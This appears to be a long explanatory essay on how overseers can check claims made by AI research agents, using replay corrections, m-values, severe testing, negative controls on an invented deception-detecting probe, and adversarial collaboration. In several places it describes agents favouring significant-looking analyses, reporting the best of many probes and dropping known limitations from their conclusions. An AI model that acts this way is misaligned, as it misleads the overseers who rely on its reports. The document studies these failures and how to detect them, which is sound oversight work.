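The ratio λ = P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen) is the selection multiplier. It compares how often the agent chooses the analysis when the result looks at least this good with how often it chooses it overall. If *a* is the share of favourable replays in which the agent chose the same analysis and *b* the share of unfavourable ones, then

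λ = a / (u × a + (1 − u) × b)

If *a* and *b* are equal, λ is 1 and the p-value does not change. If the agent never chooses the analysis on unfavourable data, *b* is 0, λ is 1/*u* and the corrected p-value is 1, so the result provides no evidence.

In an invented example, an agent reports p = 0.03 and the replays give a multiplier of 2.42. The corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.42, or about 0.073, which is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level.

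That multiplier comes from a real case with a different p-value. Writing as a researcher working with pro-immigration groups, Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna to lead with the most compelling finding about immigration and welfare. It reported that support for helping the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.0123), which those groups would not have hoped for. In replays, the model chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. This gives λ = 2.42 and a corrected p-value of about 0.030, so the finding remained significant. A multiplier from one analysis can't be assumed to hold for another, because it depends on the agent, the prompt, the data and the p-value.

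The same finding had an m-value of 0.23 when the researchers compared it with 811 analyses by agents working for pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral teams. The result was ordinary for this dataset, but the agent had still favoured it because it was significant. The two statistics measure different things, so a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other.

In the simulated trials, the correction used 640 replays per trial and reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it also missed more real effects. When the imaginary programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while a version of the replay test with only 240 replays detected it about 50% of the time.

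The guarantee is for large datasets and rests on several assumptions:

- **Fixed prompt.** The user writes the prompt before seeing any results and does not steer the agent afterwards. Replaying the agent can't reproduce the choices of a person who reads a draft and asks for something stronger.
- **Independent units.** The data come from separate units, such as people or whole countries, that the researcher can sample at random. The method does not cover time series or spatial data.
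- **Valid test.** The agent's p-value would be correct if someone had fixed the analysis in advance.
- **Accurate reporting.** The agent describes its analysis truthfully, its program carries out that analysis, and the replays correctly judge whether theirs is the same.
- **Stable selection.** The agent favours good-looking results on small subsamples at least as strongly as it does on the full data.
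- **Repeated choice.** The agent chooses the analysis often enough for the researcher to measure how often.

Most of the papers in *Into the Unknown* did not match their own code, so accurate reporting can't be assumed. An overseer should compare the paper with the code and logs before trying this correction. Stable selection is harder to check. A pattern that stands out in the full dataset may be invisible in a tenth of it, and the agent may then choose a different analysis for reasons unrelated to the p-value. Repeated choice often fails when the prompt is vague. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, no replay chose the original analysis, so the method could not give an estimate.

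### Choosing between the methods

| What the overseer wants to know | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which choices the conclusion depends on | Multiverse analysis, as in Gao and Xiao | The data, and a judgement of which options are valid made before anyone sees the results |
| Whether a result is unusual for this dataset, whoever produced it | The m-value of Miao and colleagues | The data, and a varied set of agents to supply the comparison |
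| Whether an agent favoured an analysis because it looked significant | The replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues | The same agent and prompt, and hundreds of reruns |
| Whether the wording of the request swayed the conclusion | Repeated runs with neutral and slanted prompts, as in Bertran and colleagues | The original prompt |

Multiverse analysis is usually the best place to start, because it shows the overseer which of the analyst's choices to argue about. The m-value also works on human research, where nobody can replay the analyst. Replaying is worthwhile mainly when a decision depends on one p-value and nobody can collect more data. If new data are easy to collect, the overseer can freeze the analysis and run it on a fresh sample, which avoids most of the assumptions above.

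### Analyses that no agent tries

All of these methods except the replay correction describe only the analyses that agents think of, and agents may all overlook the same one. In the finance experiment, all 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend. None used the relative-change approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen, although Gao and Xiao note that the wording of the instructions may have encouraged a trend. A multiverse built from these agents would have left out that approach. The replay correction does not need a list of alternatives, but it corrects only for selection, so it would not fix a mistake that the agent makes every time.

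Using models from several companies helps somewhat. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 OpenAI agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. But Bertran and colleagues warn that models may share blind spots from their training, and using several models would not expose the errors they share.

A fault in the data affects every analysis that uses it. Gunsilius and colleagues found that the immigration file Miao and colleagues had distributed assigned some respondents to the wrong country. They suspect that the error arose when Miao's team prepared the file for release, after the original analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues ran the experiment on both the faulty file and a corrected one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave similar results on each, so the spread of results would not have revealed the error.

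### The probe's layer, tokens and training data

Miao and colleagues suggest extending their method to evaluations of AI models, where the choice of benchmark or metric can change the conclusion. The invented agent's new probe involves similar choices. It reads layer 20 of the network, uses only the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each response, and was trained on one collection of labelled transcripts. Suppose the overseer considers 12 layers, four ways of combining tokens and five collections, which makes 240 possible probes. Before anyone computes a score, a reviewer rules out one collection because its scenarios are very similar to those in the test, which leaves 192 probes.

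The overseer trains all 192 probes and finds a median AUROC of 0.71. Only two, including the agent's, reach 0.84. The m-value is 2 × 2/192, or about 0.02, so the reported score is far from typical. If the overseer finds in the logs that the agent compared dozens of probes on the test responses and reported the best, the score is probably too high as well as unusual. The overseer should not rely on the exact m-value, because probes on neighbouring layers are nearly identical.

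It is more informative to look at which choices change the result. Suppose changing the layer or the tokens moves the score by about 0.02, but changing the training collection lowers it to 0.66. The agent's claim then holds only for probes trained on the original collection, and the overseer should find out what is special about that collection. Perhaps deceptive responses are longer than honest ones in both the original collection and the test.

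Replaying the agent would be awkward here because the method corrects p-values, so the agent would first have to restate its claim as a statistical test. The independent units are also the 40 scenarios, which leaves few to subsample. It is easier to freeze the probe that scored 0.84, have staff write 40 new scenarios, and register one more test.

All 192 probes and the new test depend on the same rule for deciding which responses are lies. If the raters mistake sincere answers for lies, every probe's score will be wrong for the same reason, even if the scores agree closely.

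## Asking whether the test could have shown the claim false

Suppose the frozen probe scores 0.85 on the 40 new scenarios, with a confidence interval entirely above the 0.80 threshold. The logs match the paper, and nobody chose the analysis after seeing the results. The agent again concludes that its probe detects when the model intends to deceive. The overseer should ask how likely the probe was to score this well if that conclusion were false. If a probe that had only learned to recognise long answers would also have passed, the result is weak evidence that this probe detects intent to deceive.

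### Popper's demand and Mayo's version of it

The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science around this question because he thought supporting cases were too easy to find. He gave the example of Sigmund Freud's and Alfred Adler's psychological theories, whose followers could explain why a man jumped into the water to save a child, and could just as readily have explained why he didn't. Popper wanted scientists to propose theories that rule out some observations, and then to try hard to refute those theories. He called a theory "corroborated" if it survived a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false.

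But Popper also rejected inductive reasoning, including any inference from a method's past record to its future reliability. He therefore could not justify calling a test severe, since that is a claim about how reliably the test exposes false theories.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo fills this gap with statistics, which can give the probability that a method leads to a mistaken conclusion. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she begins with a minimal rule. If a method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement with a claim even if the claim was false, the agreement is "bad evidence, no test". Her full requirement is that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a result that fits the claim less well if the claim were false. That probability, which she calls severity, depends on the test, the result and the claim, so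 the same experiment can test a modest claim severely and an ambitious one hardly at all.

One of Mayo's examples is a set of clinical trials at Duke University from 2007 to 2010, for which more than 100 cancer patients signed up. The trials relied on a model that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would work for each patient. Its developers had checked it on samples held back from training, but a student reported that they had kept only the samples that fitted best and dropped over half. A useless model could have passed that check. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test samples properly separate, the model predicted no better than chance. The invented agent would make the same mistake if it discarded as "ambiguous" the transcripts its probe got wrong.

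### Calculating severity

Mayo illustrates the calculation with an accident at a water plant. The plant's discharge water should average no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers take 100 readings at random times. Single readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the standard error of their average, or its typical distance from the true mean, is 10/√100, or 1 degree. The readings average 152 degrees, so the observed mean is 2 when measured in degrees above the limit.

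The engineers want to know how far above the limit the true mean, μ, really is. Take the claim that μ is greater than some value μ₁. A worse result for this claim would be a lower average. Its severity is therefore the probability of an average no higher than the observed one if μ were only μ₁:

SEV(μ > μ₁) = P(X̄ ≤ x̄; μ = μ₁) = Φ((x̄ − μ₁) / SE)

Here x̄ is the average the engineers observed, X̄ is the average they might get if they repeated the sampling, and SE is the standard error. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The formula uses μ₁ because it is the hardest case to rule out. If μ were lower, an average as high as the observed one would be even less likely.

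| Claim about the true mean | Calculation | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0 degrees above the limit | Φ(2) | 0.98 |
| More than 1 degree above | Φ(1) | 0.84 |
| More than 2 degrees above | Φ(0) | 0.50 |
| More than 3 degrees above | Φ(−1) | 0.16 |

The engineers have good evidence that the water is too hot, fair evidence that it is more than 1 degree too hot, and poor evidence that it is more than 2 degrees too hot, even though they measured an excess of 2 degrees. If the true excess were exactly 2 degrees, half of all samples would average higher than theirs. The usual conclusion that the result is statistically significant would not distinguish between these claims.

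The same reasoning applies when a result is not significant. Suppose the readings had averaged only 1 degree above the limit. The claim that the plant is within its limit would then have a severity of 0.16, but the engineers could say with a severity of 0.98 that the excess is no more than 3 degrees.

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, point out that a result at a given significance level indicates a smaller effect when the sample is larger. With 400 readings, the standard error would be half a degree, so a result two standard errors above the limit would be only 1 degree above it. The severity of "more than 1 degree above" would be 0.50 instead of 0.84. An agent can collect a million responses from a language model, and with a sample that large, almost any probe will beat guessing by a statistically significant margin.

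### The best of 20 tests

These figures assume that the engineers ran one test and would have reported it whatever it showed. Suppose instead that an agent tests 20 independent hypotheses at the usual 5% level and that all of them are false. The probability that none gives a significant result is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the agent has about a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

If the agent reports only its best result, and that result just reaches the threshold, a reader will think the finding passed a test with a severity of 0.95. But if there were no real effect, the agent's search would have produced no result that reached the threshold only 36% of the time, so the severity is about 0.36. The reported numbers are the same whether the agent ran one test or picked the best of many, but searching makes it much more likely to get them by chance. The corrections for selected analyses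 described earlier try to measure how much more likely.

A hypothesis doesn't always have to come before the data. The order matters only if it affects how easily a false claim could pass the test. Mayo gives the trivial example of counting the people in a room and then stating how many there are. The statement is well tested even though it comes from the same data that support it. Conversely, an agent can register a prediction months in advance that would have come true even if its hypothesis were false.

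### The Bayesian objection

Many Bayesian statisticians reject this way of judging evidence. They use probability to express how strongly to believe a hypothesis, and many accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence from the data depends only on how probable each hypothesis made those data. Under this principle, what the researcher would have done with different data is irrelevant. Bayesians often compare two hypotheses using the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

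Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, replies that a Bayes factor can strongly favour a claim that nobody has tested properly. Suppose someone compares "90% of swans are white" with "all swans are black" and then sees one white swan. The sighting rules out the second hypothesis, so the Bayes factor in favour of the first is infinite. But it has hardly tested the 90% figure, because it is also consistent with 30% or 60%. An overseer faces a similar problem when an agent compares its probe only with random guessing, since beating such a weak baseline does little to show what the probe detects.

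A different Bayesian objection concerns base rates. Dethier, in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, sets it out with a medical test that gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and a randomly chosen person tests positive. A healthy person would have tested negative 95% of the time, so the philosopher Colin Howson argued that the diagnosis has passed a severe test. It is still almost certainly wrong:

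P(disease | positive) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

Mayo answers that this is the wrong kind of case because the patient comes from a population with a known rate of disease, and Mayo's own approach would use that rate too. Severity is for hypotheses that have no such rate, and she thinks most hypotheses that interest scientists have none. Dethier thinks she is clearly right about this and shows that the founders of classical statistics drew the same distinction.

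Mayo also doubts that a group's rate applies to each member. *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), a post on her blog, discusses Isaac, a student who has high test results and comes from a town where only one student in 1,000 is ready for college. She calls it a fallacy to infer from the town's rate that Isaac had a one-in-1,000 chance of being ready.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein argues that passing a severe test is not a good enough reason to believe a hypothesis unless the hypothesis is also probable. Dethier thinks the critics have not shown that probability is what matters here, but also doubts that Mayo's positive arguments will persuade anyone who does not already favour her approach.

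Research agents make the base-rate objection harder to dismiss, because their claims do come in something like populations. Suppose an agent generates 1,000 hypotheses, of which ten are true, and tests each at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true one. About 50 false hypotheses and eight true ones will pass, so roughly six in seven of its findings will be wrong. An overseer deciding how far to trust the agent's output would want to know this error rate, but in a field without ground truth, nobody knows how many of the 1,000 hypotheses are true. The overseer can more easily estimate whether a particular test would have caught a particular mistake. A reasonable policy is to discount evidence from low-severity tests and to treat a pass on a severe test as grounds for further work but not yet for belief.

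### Why severity is hard to calculate in a young field

The engineers could calculate severity because statisticians know how averages behave when the true mean is 150 degrees. An overseer cannot calculate it for the probe because no theory predicts what a probe would score if it detected something other than deception.

No theory predicts what a good probe should score. The agent might expect its probe to work on lies that the model wasn't instructed to tell, but it has no reason to expect a score of 0.85 instead of 0.70, so any score above 0.5 would fit its prediction.

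Paul Meehl, co-author of the 1955 paper on construct validity, saw the same weakness in the "soft" areas of psychology. In 1967, he observed that psychologists usually predict only a direction, such as that one group will score higher than another. Since nearly everything in psychology is at least slightly related to everything else, the true difference is hardly ever exactly zero. A large enough study will therefore find a difference, and about half the time it will be in the predicted direction, even if the theory is worthless. More precise measurement thus makes theories in psychology easier to confirm, whereas it makes theories in physics harder to confirm, because physicists typically predict a specific value. Mayo and Spanos quote Meehl as saying that a test like the psychologists' puts a theory at only "a feeble risk". His point also applies to probes, because a network's activations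 reflect so much about a text that a probe can probably separate most pairs of transcript collections, however they are labeled.

Mayo accepts much of this but thinks Meehl blamed the wrong thing. A significance test supports only the claim that a difference exists. Ronald Fisher, who developed such tests, said that even a genuine effect does not establish the theory offered to explain it. To support the theory, researchers must also show that the difference would not regularly appear if the theory were false. Fisher could do this in his controlled trials of fertiliser, because if the fertiliser did nothing, a well-run trial would give no reason to expect larger yields on the treated plots.

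Failed predictions can be just as hard to interpret. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis predicts an observation only in combination with other assumptions, such as that the instruments work. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general, arguing that people can keep any belief if they are willing to revise enough others. If the probe had failed on the new scenarios, the agent could have defended its claim by saying, perhaps correctly, that the raters mislabelled the responses, that the model believed its false statements, or that the scenarios gave the model no real reason to lie.

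Mayo argues that researchers can often locate the fault by testing the assumptions separately. Her example is kuru, a fatal brain disease among the Fore people of New Guinea. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid (DNA or RNA), but kuru appeared to spread through a protein alone. Stanley Prusiner, who studied such diseases, at first suspected a mistake in his own work. However, the infectious material survived boiling, ultraviolet light and other treatments that kill viruses and bacteria, at least one of which should have worked if nucleic acid had been responsible. Substances that destroy proteins did disable it. Biologists could settle the matter because they already understood what each treatment does. Researchers studying deception in language models have fewer tools they understand that well, so it can take them longer to rule out a bad excuse.

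### Controls that need little theory

When researchers cannot calculate what would happen if their claim were false, they can sometimes create a situation where it is false and run their test there.

A negative control is the simplest version. A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests pure water, and a positive result from the water reveals contamination. The honest mistakes and fictional villains in the probe's registered plan are also negative controls. A baseline goes further by repeating the whole procedure after destroying what the procedure is supposed to detect. For example, a researcher can shuffle the labels on the training data or replace a network's learned weights with random numbers. If the procedure still gives an impressive result, the original result was not evidence for the claim.

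Some well-known methods for explaining neural networks failed a control of this kind. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. This ruins the network's ability to classify, so a map that explains its decisions ought to change. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, looked much the same even after the researchers randomised the upper layers. People had found these maps convincing because they outlined the object, but a simple edge detector does this too, without a trained network.

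Two other methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, passed. This rules out only one kind of error, since a map can depend on what the network learned and still misrepresent why the network assigned a label. But the check needed no theory of what a correct explanation looks like, and it exposed a fault that people had missed when they inspected the maps.

Interventions and predictions in new settings require a little more theory, because the researcher has to say what should happen. In an intervention, the researcher changes the supposed cause and checks whether the effect changes as expected. A new setting is most useful if the claim and its main rival imply different results there. Von Klinski and colleagues built tests of this kind for lie-detecting probes, separating truth from things that usually accompany it.

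### Controls for the deception probe

The overseer suspected earlier that deceptive responses might simply be longer than honest ones. The results below are invented, but each of these checks takes little effort.

| Check | What the overseer does | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Shuffles the "honest" and "deceptive" labels in the training data, retrains the probe, and tests it on the 40 new scenarios, 200 times | 0.34 to 0.67 |
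| Untrained network | Trains and tests the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights | 0.74 |
| Length alone | Ranks the responses by their number of words | 0.77 |
| Matched length | Uses the agent's probe, but compares each deceptive response only with honest ones of similar length | 0.68 |

None of the 200 probes with shuffled labels comes close to 0.85, so luck is a poor explanation for the agent's result. This baseline is fair because the agent froze its probe before the new test. If the agent had picked the best of 192 probes using the test responses, the overseer would have to repeat that selection in each of the 200 runs.

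The result from the untrained network is more damaging. That network has learned nothing and cannot intend anything, yet a probe on it scores 0.74. Its activations still carry information about which words a response contains and how many there are. Response length alone scores even higher, and when the overseer compares responses of similar length, the agent's probe drops to 0.68. The experiment was a severe test of whether the probe does better than chance, but a weak test of whether it detects deception, because a word count would have come close to passing.

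Suppose the agent retrains its probe on transcripts matched for length, and the probe scores 0.81 on a new test matched in the same way. The overseer can then test the claim about intent more directly, for example by having the model make the same false statement to two listeners, one who will rely on it and one who the model knows is already aware of the truth. A probe that detects false statements should score both cases about equally, while one that detects an intention to deceive should score the first higher. The claim about intent could easily fail this test.

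The overseer could also add the probe's direction to the model's activations while it answers, or subtract it, and count how often the model lies. A large enough change in any direction disturbs a model, so the overseer should compare the results with those from random directions of the same size. If only the probe's direction changes the rate of lying, that is evidence that the model uses something the probe detects. If the rate stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the intervention may have been too weak, or the probe may detect a by-product of deception that doesn't affect whether the model lies.

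The overseer can limit excuses after a failure by adding a positive control, a case where the effect should certainly appear. Instructed lies would work here because the probe has already detected them. If it detects them again but misses the uninstructed lies in the same batch, the agent can't blame broken code. The agent should also list in advance the assumptions it might blame for a failure, such as the raters' accuracy, so the overseer can check them separately.

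### Whether agents try to refute their own claims

The overseer would have less to do if research agents ran such checks themselves. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents treat evidence in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks were mainly procedural, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a limited sample by adding reagents.

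For a sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and marked which steps depended on which. In 68% of these runs, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief in response to a refutation in only 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%. In a check of 25 runs, the automatic labels matched human labels 95.7% of the time.

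The 26% is hard to interpret because an agent whose first guess was right had nothing to revise. Ignored evidence was also most common in the procedural tasks (82%), where it may matter least. But the rate was 60% in tasks that depended on testing hypotheses, and 63% of runs on those tasks contained an untested claim. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that a score based only on final answers would reveal none of this.

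All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are better at noticing problems. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 203 life-science tasks in September. Many tasks contained a hidden fault, while others used sound data with identical instructions. In one task, the agent had to find regions of the genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The software's default setting suits narrow regions, but this mark covers broad ones, so an agent that kept the default got a result that looked complete but was wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, with 78.1 out of 100, while the much older GPT-4.1 scored 39.8.

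Even so, the models earned full marks on only 34.2% of the tasks that tested whether they could verify an analysis. Agents repeatedly recognised a limitation and then left it out of their conclusions. An overseer can look for such omissions by checking whether every problem mentioned in an agent's logs appears in the paper. Agents also lost marks for rejecting sound data, so an agent that raises many objections is not necessarily a good critic.

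In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (April 2026) proposed that agents should have to try to refute what they report. In their small demonstration, two agents with opposite instructions analysed the same US health survey. As in the earlier studies of slanted prompts, each agent found what it was told to find, in this case about vitamin D and depression.

Under Fa and Culjak's "falsification-first" standard, a claim based on existing data is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to disprove it. The agent must propose other explanations and run checks that the claim would probably fail if one of those explanations were true. Authors would submit an analysis that others can run, and reviewers would set their own agents to attack the main claim. Researchers always knew that such checks were worthwhile but often lacked the time. Fa and Culjak argue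 that agents remove this excuse because they can attack an analysis with as little effort as they need to produce one.

Fa and Culjak cite a system called POPPER as evidence that this is feasible. It designs a series of tests that could falsify a hypothesis and combines the results in a way that controls the rate of false positives. In one comparison, it validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with PhDs, in a fraction of the time. But POPPER only reanalyses existing databases, and Fa and Culjak also want agents to design new experiments. New experiments are slow and expensive in biology, but an agent that studies a language model can usually run one within minutes, so overseers in that field could reasonably demand new experiments now.

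The proposal works only if the attacks are good. Surviving many attacks is little evidence for a claim unless each would probably have succeeded if the claim were false. An agent trying to get its deception probe to pass could report 50 tests with shuffled labels and never check the length of the responses. A researcher who expects the probe to fail is more likely to think to check the length.

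## Having rival theorists design the deciding experiment

People who doubt a claim often have a better idea than its author of where it might fail. In peer review, they usually give their opinion after the experiment is over, when the author already has a result to defend. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design the study together and agree, before anyone collects data, what each possible result would mean. Both sides have to accept the test, whereas ordinary preregistration commits only the side that chose it.

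### Early cases

In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had evidence for opposite views on whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. According to a retrospective by SIOP, a professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, the two recruited a third psychologist, Edwin Locke, as mediator, reviewed each other's studies, and designed new experiments together. They published four experiments in 1988 and traced most of the conflict to a detail of procedure. When assigning a goal, Erez gave people only brief instructions, while Latham also gave them reasons to accept it.

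The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later gave the method its name. His best-known attempt, with Ralph Hertwig in 2001, concerned a puzzle about a woman called Linda. After reading a description of her, many people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked how many women out of 100 fit each description, and that some people had misread "bank tellers and feminists" as including anyone who was either. Kahneman disagreed. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, they tested several wordings. Asking for numbers did not remove the error by itself, but Hertwig's clearer wordings did once they took the filler items out of the questionnaire. Kahneman and Hertwig published different interpretations of this result.

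Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman also proposed a protocol for other researchers. Together with what later teams have learned, it gives roughly these steps:

1. **Choose the parties.** Each side needs a representative whom its own camp takes seriously and who is willing to be wrong in public.
2. **Appoint an arbiter.** Both sides must trust this person, who settles disputes about the design, records the predictions and controls the data.
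3. **State the disagreement.** Both sides write it down in words they accept. Some disputes dissolve here, because the two sides were using one word for different things.
4. **Derive conflicting predictions.** The parties look for an experiment in which their theories imply different results.
5. **Agree what each result would mean.** Each side says which results would change its mind, and how it would interpret the ones it does not expect.
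6. **Run the study.** People with no stake in the outcome should collect and analyse the data. The 2001 protocol advises both sides to expect an inconclusive first study and to let each propose a follow-up.
7. **Publish together.** Everyone signs the report of the results, and each side adds its own comments.

### Two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious use of the method so far is in consciousness science, which has no agreed way to choose between its theories. A 2021 survey counted 29 theories, according to Zimmer (2025), who covered the project for *The New York Times*. The Cogitate Consortium picked two of the most prominent.

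According to global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this broadcast, which begins with a surge of activity called ignition. In integrated information theory (IIT), Giulio Tononi and colleagues start with the features of experience itself, such as its unity and rich detail, and ask what kind of physical system could have them. They propose a network whose parts influence one another so thoroughly that the whole does more than the separate parts could. IIT's proponents expect to find this network mainly at the back of the cortex.

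Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They showed 256 people clearly visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. Participants watched for particular targets, such as one face, so some kinds of picture mattered to the task and others did not. The researchers compared the two to separate brain activity related to seeing from activity related to doing the task.

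Every recording method has limits, so they used three. Functional MRI (120 people) tracks blood flow and shows well where brain activity happens, but not exactly when. Magnetoencephalography (102 people) detects the brain's magnetic fields and is fast, but less precise about location. Electrodes inside the brain (34 people) are good at both, but only epilepsy patients who already need them can take part, and doctors decide where to place them for medical reasons.

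The theorists helped write the predictions, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the predictions in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, four months before the consortium presented its findings at a conference. For the two methods that do not need surgery, the teams used a third of the data to settle the details of the analysis, registered those details, and then ran the test on the other two-thirds.

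| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about what a person sees? | Mainly the back of the cortex, and adding the front should not help. This held. | The prefrontal cortex must carry it. This held for the kind of picture, but mostly not for finer details. |
| How does the brain maintain the experience? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. This held for the kind of picture, but not for the direction a face was turned. | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it disappears. Only the response to its appearance showed up. |
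| Which areas work together? | Areas at the back stay synchronised throughout. This failed. | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with specialised visual areas. This failed on the registered measure, but an exploratory measure supported it. |

The workspace theory's predictions did worst for the moment when a picture vanished. The participant's experience changes from a face to a blank screen, so the theory implied a second ignition. Of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted response both when it appeared and when it vanished. As a positive control, the same analysis found this pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas.

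The researchers also trained classifiers to identify pictures from brain activity, much as the invented agent trained its probe on a network's activations. A classifier could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the cortex, and with about 70% accuracy using prefrontal electrodes. But only the electrodes at the back revealed which way a face was turned, even though participants could plainly see it. If the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person experiences, that information should have been present in its activity too.

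IIT's main failure concerned synchrony. The theory predicted lasting, high-frequency synchrony between early visual areas and areas specialised for faces or objects, but the synchrony observed was brief and at low frequencies. This is weaker evidence than the missing second ignition, because only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The lack of a lasting trace of a face's direction may be a bigger problem for IIT, since all three recording methods could detect the direction at the back of the cortex.

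### How the theorists responded

Neither camp gave up its theory. IIT's proponents wrote in the paper's supplement that the results supported their overall claim, because the back of the cortex seemed sufficient for experience. They blamed the failed prediction partly on a shortage of electrodes and acknowledged that they might have predicted the wrong frequencies. They also objected that the final analysis included electrodes the registered plan would have excluded. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge relaxing the rule for selecting electrodes, but report that a stricter selection gave similar results.

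*GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, a reply defending the workspace theory, counts the ignition when pictures appeared as a success, particularly because it occurred even for pictures that didn't matter to the task. It also says that the study used only clearly visible pictures, so the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This does limit what the study could show, but Dehaene had helped to develop the predictions for this design, and the limit does not explain why one of them failed.

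A related experiment on monkeys and mice shows how a theory's predictions can change from one test to the next. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the workspace theory makes no strong prediction about the moment a stimulus disappears, on the grounds that an animal may stop paying attention to a stimulus it doesn't need for its task and so may not notice when it goes. This is plausible, but how long a picture stayed on the screen didn't matter to Cogitate's participants either, and the theory did make the prediction in that experiment. Because the earlier prediction is on record, anyone can see the difference and ask whether the new reasoning is sound.

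### The accusation of pseudoscience

The collaboration did not prevent conflict in the wider field. Zimmer reports that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the paper for *Nature* in July 2023 and judged that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. That September he and others published an open letter, eventually signed by 124 experts, which called IIT pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, and pointed out that the theory might imply that even plants are slightly conscious.

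Liad Mudrik, one of Cogitate's leaders, replied in Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* that her team had tested IIT and falsified one of its predictions. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues argue in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness* that the accusation exposes a crisis in the dominant approach, which explains consciousness in terms of the computations a brain performs, whereas IIT starts from experience itself. They call the dispute a clash of two paradigms. This fits Kuhn's account of paradigms, since the two sides disagree about what a theory of consciousness should explain as well as about which theory is right.

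Mudrik's answer is partly right, because proponents who risk a prediction and lose have tested their theory as Popper wanted. But the critics have a point that only part of each theory was at risk. Ferrante and colleagues say they tested predictions about where and how consciousness arises in the brain, because the theories' mathematical or computational cores are difficult to test directly. A theorist can therefore give up the failed prediction and keep the core.

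Another critic, the psychologist Joel Snyder, told Zimmer that other theories could have generated the same predictions. Ferrante and colleagues partly agree. Several theories predict that the prefrontal cortex carries the content of experience, so the failure of that prediction counts against all of them, and its success would not have singled out the workspace theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the more important lesson of Cogitate concerns what the measurements can distinguish. A contest between two theories can show that both have problems, but it provides much weaker evidence that the winner is true.

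Cogitate also had no agreed way to add up its results. When a theory passes one test and fails another, whether it is ahead of its rival can depend on how much each test counts. The consortium had weighted the predictions beforehand but did not turn the weights into an overall score, and it called for a formal method of doing so. A sister project, Intrepid, has adopted one. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes an experiment on the part of the eye that has no light receptors. IIT predicts that the different wiring there will distort a person's sense of space, even where there is no neural activity. Intrepid will combine the results with those of its other experiments in a Bayesian comparison of the theories, using predictions that the theorists registered in advance.

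The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded Cogitate, is supporting a series of further tests of this kind, and idw's *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025) reported that the Cogitate team was completing a second experiment.

### Forecasters who disagreed about AI risk

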